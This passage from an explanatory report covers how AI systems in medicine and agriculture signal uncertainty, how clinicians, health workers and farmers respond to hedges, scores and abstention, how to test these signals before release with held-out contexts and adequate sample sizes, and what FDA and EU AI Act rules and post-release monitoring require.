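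Japanese had the highest estimated risk even though GPT-4o used doubtful phrases most often in that language, in 59% of answers. The same bilingual people relied on answers with doubtful phrases more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because such phrases are a normal part of polite Japanese. A team that translates "I think it's rust" word for word may therefore weaken the warning. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the results may not extend to languages such as Tamil or Swahili.

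Leaving out doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely more on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, than on confidently worded ones. Plain answers are common because models rarely express uncertainty unless prompted to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people whose preferences developers use to train language models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

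### Numbers, hedges and highlighted words

A good signal makes people more careful with wrong answers but not with right ones. Hedging may not do this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate.

Stating uncertainty as a frequency may work better, for example "in 3 of 10 cases like this, the software is wrong". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. But the accuracy of a frequency depends on calibration, so a figure from the old context could give false reassurance in a new one.

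More detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

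Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, possibly because an answer with a few red words looks mostly certain. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without increasing agreement, and the step-by-step scores also led them to check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard for people without medical training.

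### How clinicians respond

Some clinicians would like their software to show when it is uncertain. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. But there is little evidence on how clinicians use this information. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested showing clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, seeing the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

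Clinicians may barely react when a model signals uncertainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnosis was 7.69 when the display showed that the AI was uncertain and 7.82 when it showed that the AI was confident. When the display left this out, the averages were 7.47 for images on which the AI was uncertain and 7.54 for images on which it was confident. Showing the AI's uncertainty therefore widened the gap only from 0.07 to 0.13 points.

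Showing uncertainty can also make physicians trust the software more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of infected tissue. When they could see the uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement if the display directed the physicians to the doubtful areas, but trust and speed don't measure whether they caught more errors.

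The clearest evidence on abstention comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that either gave a score for every condition or withheld its wrong scores and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few for which it was correct but the researchers withheld it to make the abstention less accurate.

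| | No AI | AI's scores shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Average difficulty rating (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Abstention eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between abstention and no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the scores for the other conditions may have distracted them. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

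This is a serious problem for most published tests of referral, which assume that people decide as well after an abstention as they would without AI. A team applying the cost rule makes the same error if it estimates r from clinicians' unaided performance. If a missed treatment costs 10, the 11 additional misses per 100 needed treatments add 1.1 to the average cost of referring a case that needs treatment, which is more than the whole referral cost of 1 in the first example.

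The result may not apply when a model abstains on the whole case, because clinicians then see no other scores that could distract them. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation study in which the AI either showed or withheld its entire output, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Clinicians might also be more careful with real patients than in an online survey. But the results are still a reason to add an instruction to the message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed. Please check for it yourself", and to test whether it reduces missed treatments.

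### Health workers and farmers

There is much less evidence on people who use these systems in the field. The health workers in Rajasthan generally trusted ASHABot, especially because it indicated when it couldn't answer. This is encouraging, since developers may worry that doing so drives users away. However, the finding comes from interviews with 18 active users, and Ramjee and colleagues did not measure whether the health workers were better at spotting the chatbot's wrong answers. The nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their replies.

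The available evidence on farmers is mostly about their opinions. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 Ghanaian farmers about an advice service in which an extension officer checks the AI's draft. They strongly agreed that knowing about this check increased their trust, and a button for calling the officer increased it further. The survey doesn't show what they would do with an unchecked answer that the AI had marked as uncertain.

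A survey of more than 800 farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, reported by Collis and colleagues, shows two obstacles that any warning would face. A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, although 30% of those surveyed had a university or other higher degree. Among farmers who had not acted on the advice, half said they couldn't get the necessary supplies or lacked the money. Telling a farmer to send a sample to a laboratory is useless if none is nearby or the test costs too much.

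None of these field studies compared what farmers or health workers did with and without an uncertainty signal, so we don't know whether a farmer who reads "rust or blight" will wait, call someone, spray for both or stop using the app. The studies also didn't measure whether such messages alarm people, for example by leading a worried parent to make an expensive trip to a hospital. The higher difficulty ratings in the American experiment suggest that abstention can make a case seem worse, but the participants were clinicians judging other people's illnesses.

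## How can the signal be verified before deployment?

A team can verify the signal by fixing the confidence threshold, then testing the exact version it plans to release on labeled cases from each place, device, language and season in which people will use it. The usual test on randomly held-out data can't verify the signal in these contexts because those data come from the same contexts as the training data. Even a good local test provides little evidence about rare emergencies unless the team counts them separately, and it can't cover changes after release.

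### The test in order

1. List the contexts of use: the places, groups of people, languages, seasons and instruments. Also list inputs the system should refuse, such as crops missing from its labels.
2. Hold out whole contexts. To find out whether a model works in a new district, keep every photograph from the test districts out of the training data. The same applies to devices, seasons and languages.
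3. Collect labeled cases in each context. They should be a random sample of what users really send, and the people who label them shouldn't see the model's answers.
4. Fix the model, the threshold and the wording of the message. A team that sets the threshold with local labels, as in the language tests that used 50 to 500 per language, needs a second local sample to test it.
5. Report accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE), ranking quality, coverage and accepted-case error for each context separately.
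6. Run the system silently beside normal practice.
7. Compare the results with conditions for release that the team wrote down before seeing them.

Four districts, three kinds of phone, two languages and two seasons make 48 combinations, more than most teams can test. A reasonable compromise is to test the most common combinations, include every district, phone, language and season at least once, and refer cases from any combination that contains something untested or on which the model does badly.

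### How random splits flatter a model

Random splits inflate a model's test score most when copies of the same observation end up in both the training and the test data. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) found this in their own project, described in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*. Their table of wheat and maize yields had 414 rows but only 46 distinct observations, because merging it with a temperature file had produced nine rows for each one. The results below are for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average yield.

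| Split | R² with the copies | R² without the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Whole years held out | −0.20 | 0.24 |
| Training on earlier years only | not reported | −0.40 |

Removing the copies was not enough, because wheat and maize share the same temperature and pesticide figures in any given year, and a random split can still put one crop in the training data and the other in the test data.

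The last row matters most for a tool that people will use next season. Asif and colleagues gave another model the calendar year as an input. Its typical error was 0.14 tonnes per hectare for held-out years, which usually fell between training years, but 0.33 for years after the training data, about the same as for a straight line through past yields. A seasonal test should therefore use seasons later than those in the training data.

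Random splits don't always understate a model's error. On separate wheat data from 36 districts, a random split and a split by season gave almost the same error, because the rows were distinct and the seasons differed little. Most of the variation was between districts, and the study did not test the models on districts left out of training.

The project also included a classifier that labels maize leaves as healthy or diseased. It was right on 771 of 772 held-out photographs from PlantVillage, the laboratory collection. Asif and colleagues then looked for new test images in another public collection of 4,188 maize photographs, but 3,852 of them turned out to be copies of PlantVillage pictures. The classifier made no mistakes on a sample of 800 of these copies. It recognized 324 of the 336 new photographs (96.4%) as diseased.

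This is far better than other PlantVillage models have done on field photographs, but the test was much easier. All 336 leaves were diseased, so a classifier that called every unfamiliar leaf diseased would have scored 100%. The rate of false alarms on healthy leaves is unknown, and none of the photographs came from the part of Punjab where the team works. The 12 missed leaves had "healthy" probabilities between 0.59 and 0.92. A threshold of 0.95 would have referred all 12, but perhaps many correctly classified leaves too.

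Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, searched for duplicates on a larger scale, among 117,546 plant images from public sources. They found 3,233 duplicate pairs split across the existing training, validation and test sets. Most were exact copies, and 357 were near-copies. They rebuilt the collection with 109,107 images in 120 classes and kept related images in the same set. A small network for phones still classified 98.46% of the new test images correctly.

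Removing duplicates doesn't make a test independent of the training data. Ahmed and Abbas found that a simple classifier could name the right class 24% of the time using only the pictures' borders and 21% of the time using only technical metadata, compared with less than 1% by guessing. Pictures in the same class often share a source, so a network can partly learn the source instead of the disease. The study therefore doesn't show how well the network would do on a new farm.

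Ahmed and Abbas's test of confidence is still a useful example. They chose thresholds on the validation images and then applied them once to the test images. The threshold meant to give 95% coverage accepted 94.8% of the test images, and 99.67% of the accepted answers were right.

The study also shows why a team should test the exact file it will release. Ahmed and Abbas first trained a large network, which made 244 errors on the test images, while the small phone version made 252. But at the thresholds for 95% coverage, the large network's accepted answers included about 29 errors and the phone version's about 51 (calculated from the study's percentages). The phone version was almost as accurate but worse at flagging its own mistakes, which comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

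*UAV-based disease and pest detection using AI* (Eeckhout, Spanoghe and Maes, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers on detecting crop diseases and pests from drones. Only 10% of the papers tested their models on fully independent data. Nearly half used a single flight over a single field, and most of those with several fields split the images at random between training and testing.

### Holding out villages and scanners

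Kumar, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection*, used a stricter split. They trained a network on 17,655 photographs of chilli leaves from one Indian village and tuned its settings on photographs from another. They then tested it on 760 photographs from two further villages, taken with three phones they had not used in the first two. The network classified 95.13% of the test photographs correctly.

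Crop models can therefore work on new farms and phones, at least when the change is modest. Here the villages were all in one district of Tamil Nadu, the photographs came from the same six months, and the three labels were healthy leaves and early or severe signs of one virus. Kumar and colleagues also compared many smaller versions of the network on the same 760 photographs, so the best of those scores are probably a little too high. Testing the signal would also require measuring coverage and the error rate on accepted cases in these villages.

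Results can differ even between models with the same design. When Kumar and colleagues trained one very small network three times, its average accuracy was 71%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A team that retrains a model after it passes the test has to repeat the test.

Testing a model on devices excluded from its training can reveal failures that an average hides. Özcan and Allaf (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, tested networks that mark anatomical points on X-rays of the head, which orthodontists use to plan treatment. They trained a network on images from six devices and tested it on a seventh, repeating this for each device. The average error was 4.95 millimeters on excluded devices and about 2.72 on familiar ones, compared with a common clinical limit of 2.

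With only seven devices, the rise in average error could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The differences between devices were clearer. Error ranged from 1.89 millimeters on the best device to 7.94 on the worst, and both results changed little when the researchers repeated the training. A clinic with the worst device would have learned little about its own error from the average, or from thousands more images taken on the other devices.

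Özcan and Allaf also trained four kinds of network on this collection and tested them on another. The network that did best on familiar images had an error of 2.47 millimeters on them and 11.13 on the other collection, while the one that did worst went from 3.04 to 7.73. As with the retinal networks tested in India, a team that chose a network by its results on familiar images would have chosen badly. They recommend that each center test a system on the center's own devices before relying on it.

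A failed test can show which data are missing. Training on a balanced mixture of both collections reduced the errors on each to between about 2.1 and 3.5 millimeters. A team that adds images to the training data can no longer test on them, so it needs new images to check the retrained model.

### How many labeled cases does a test need?

Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that accepted-case error is at most 5%. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.95 to the power n. The team needs enough cases to make this chance at most 5%:

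$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

It therefore needs 59 accepted cases without an error. If it allows up to k errors, n must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,n-i}\le 0.05$$

Labeled cases on which the model abstains don't count toward n. At 60% coverage, 59 accepted cases require about 98 labeled cases in that context (59/0.6). The last two columns show how often a system with a lower true error rate would pass.

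| Errors allowed | Accepted cases | Labeled cases at 60% coverage | Passes if true error is 1% | Passes if true error is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 98 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 155 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 207 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 255 | 93% | 63% |

The smallest test takes little effort to run but rejects many good systems. A system that is wrong in only 2% of accepted cases would fail it 70% of the time.

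The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it instead starts with 59 accepted cases and moves to the next row each time it finds too many errors to pass, a system with a true error rate of 5% has about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four rows, instead of 5%.

These numbers also assume that the cases are independent. Ten photographs from one farm may share a crop variety, a phone and a disease, so the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong. If each farm sends m photographs and the correlation between errors on the same farm is ρ, then n photographs are worth about

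$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten photographs per farm and a correlation of 0.3, 59 photographs are worth about 16. One photograph per farm, or one visit per patient, avoids the problem.

About 100 labeled cases give only rough values for the other measures. If the team sorts them into ten groups by confidence, a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 85% of the time would still have an ECE of roughly 0.09 by chance. The team can use fewer groups or compare average confidence with accuracy. If the model gets 85 cases right and 13 wrong, an AUROC of 0.74 could be off by more than 0.1 in either direction.

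### Rare emergencies need a separate count

A system can pass the test above while missing every emergency. Suppose 2% of the messages a triage model accepts are emergencies, and the model labels all the emergencies routine but gets every other message right. Its error rate on accepted messages is 2%, so it would pass the 153-case test 63% of the time.

To show that a system misses at most 5% of emergencies, the team must test it on 59 emergencies and find no misses. If 2% of messages are emergencies, a random sample would need about 2,950 messages to include that many. This standard is loose, because a service that receives 1,000 emergencies a year could meet it and miss 50 of them. To show that the system misses at most 1%, the team would need to test it on 299 emergencies and find no misses.

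Crop diseases raise the same problem. Fifteen of the 120 classes in Ahmed and Abbas's collection had fewer than 20 test images. If a model gets all 20 images of a disease right, its true error rate on that disease could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With only four images, all classified correctly, it could be as high as 53%.

A team can deliberately collect emergencies for the test set, for example from past hospital records. It should report results on these cases separately, because the test set no longer has the same mix of cases as normal use. Records tend to contain emergencies that somebody recognized, so those the model meets in use may be harder. The team should count a referred emergency as caught only if someone reads the referral in time. If answers were as slow as those in the Rajasthan trial, referred emergencies would often count as missed.

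### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the people who make decisions don't see its output. This exposes the system to blurred photographs, incomplete records and unusual messages that a prepared test set may leave out. The trial also shows how many cases the system would refer to staff.

Reviewers need to label a random sample of both the cases the model accepted and the cases where it abstained. If they check only the abstentions, they never see the errors the model made with high confidence. A reviewer who finds a missed emergency should alert the clinic, even though this slightly disturbs the trial.

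A team may collect enough cases long before it has seen enough variety. A clinic with 50 cases a day and 60% coverage gets 153 accepted cases in just over five days, but one week in the dry season provides little evidence about malaria in the rainy season. An advice service for farmers would also have to pay agronomists to examine a sample of the photographs or fields, because many farmers get no other diagnosis to compare with the model's.

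A silent trial can't show how people respond to the signal. Jabbour and colleagues, for example, found missed treatments when their AI abstained. After the silent trial, the team should show the signal to a small group of users and compare their decisions with those of people working without the system.

### Conditions for release

The team should decide in advance what it will do in each context. The table gives an example. Its 5% limit is a placeholder, since the right limit depends on the consequences of mistakes and referrals.

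| Result in one context | Decision |
|---|---|
| The system passes the error and emergency tests, and staff can handle the referrals | Release it there |
| It passes both tests, but there are too many referrals for the staff | Add staff or limit the number of users |
| It fails the error test, but confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well | Raise the threshold and test again on new cases |
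| It fails the error test, and confidence barely separates them | Retrain the model, or refer every case |
| There are too few labeled cases to tell | Refer every case until there are enough |

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes writing such conditions into an agreement between the vendor and the health system. The vendor supplies evidence on calibration, on results for patient subgroups, and on whether uncertainty rises with unfamiliar data. The health system checks this evidence every year and after an update or a change in its patients. If a measure moves too far from its value at release, the remedies range from recalibrating the AI system to suspending it. Kelly notes that many of these measures have no accepted limit, so each health system has to set its own.

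### Can anything replace local labels?

Local labels are expensive, so teams often use substitutes. These can reveal a bad system, but they can't show that a system is safe to release.

A team can test the signal by adding artificial blur, noise or cloud to images for which it already knows the right answers, and it can vary the severity of the damage. If the model stays confident as the images become unreadable, the signal has failed. But a model that passes may still fail on something nobody simulated, such as a new disease or a satellite image from the wrong season. A simulation can also leave out part of the system, as in the Kenyan insurance tests, where only the first network's photographs were damaged.

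The comparison of 14 languages showed that test questions translated by a language model are too easy. Even a perfect translation keeps the topics and style of the original, so it won't contain Hindi typed in Roman letters or questions about illnesses that are rare where the original test was written.

Some methods estimate accuracy from unlabeled data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence. Another finds the threshold at home for which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then measures the share above that threshold in the new context. For the invented leaf-disease model abroad, the first method gives 83.5% and the second 77%, but the true accuracy is 53%. (For the second, the threshold falls within the group of answers with 0.80 confidence, so nine-tenths of that group count as above it.)

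Both methods assume that answers with the same confidence are equally accurate in both places. If only the mix of easy and hard cases had changed, the average confidence would have equaled the accuracy abroad. But in the example, answers with 95% confidence were right only 60% of the time abroad, and unlabeled data cannot reveal that.

A third method counts how often several models agree, which is misleading when they make the same mistakes. A low estimate from any of the three methods is a good reason to delay a release and investigate, while a high one only suggests that collecting local labels is worth the expense.

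### What do the rules require?

The most detailed American advice is a non-binding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software. The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025, and in July 2026 its web page still marked the recommendations as a draft and "not for implementation."

The draft covers several of the steps above. The FDA recommends that manufacturers list compatible input devices, data acquisition methods, intended users and settings of use. It suggests evaluating performance across subgroups and warns that results can differ between healthcare settings and input devices. It also reserves the term "test data" for data not used in development, which would exclude images used to tune a model.

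Binding American rules on medical device quality are more general, and have required manufacturers to test devices under "actual or simulated use conditions". In February 2026 the international standard ISO 13485 replaced most of the old text, but the FDA describes the standard's requirements as substantially similar to the old ones.

The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Kelly's summary, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must test that accuracy and declare the measures they used. The test data must be representative enough for the intended purpose. The instructions must help users interpret the output, and providers must monitor the system after release. A provider still has to justify its own accuracy limit because the requirement sets no number.

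These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since the summer, amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to the law firm CMS, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 for the full roll-out.

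AI in medical devices remains high-risk under the EU AI Act, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone high-risk use. The amended law lets the Commission waive individual requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

Farm advice does not seem to fall under a comparable rule. The FDA's recommendations concern medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone high-risk uses in Europe, and Reed Smith reports that the amendment added none. An app that names a crop disease is therefore probably outside the high-risk category, while one that helps a bank decide whether to lend to a farmer could be inside it. Most farm-advice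 services in Europe and the United States would run a test like the one above only if they chose to or if a funder or buyer required it.

### What must monitoring record?

No test before release can include a disease or phone that has not yet appeared, or a later change in what a symptom means, as happened with fever during Covid-19. Users may also change how they use the system once they trust it.

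The model can change if an outside company runs it. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A team that relies on such a service should record the model's version with each answer and repeat the test after an update.

Monitoring accuracy alone is not enough. In a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury, also described by Guan and colleagues, the models continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, but the risk percentages they gave matched actual outcomes less closely. A hospital that used a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to treat could have treated too many or too few patients without any change in the ranking.

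For each case, the system should record:

- the date, place, language, device and software version
- the model's answer, its confidence, any novelty score and the threshold in force
- whether the system accepted the answer, and the exact message it displayed
- what the user did next, and how long any referral took
- the confirmed diagnosis or outcome, if there is one

Staff also need to check a random sample of accepted cases in each context, including those with very high confidence. Otherwise, confirmed diagnoses will come mostly from patients who returned or farmers who complained. If staff check ten accepted cases a week in a district, they need six weeks to collect 59, and small rises in error take much longer to detect. Changes in coverage, average confidence and the frequency of each answer appear sooner, so staff can use them to decide when to check more cases.
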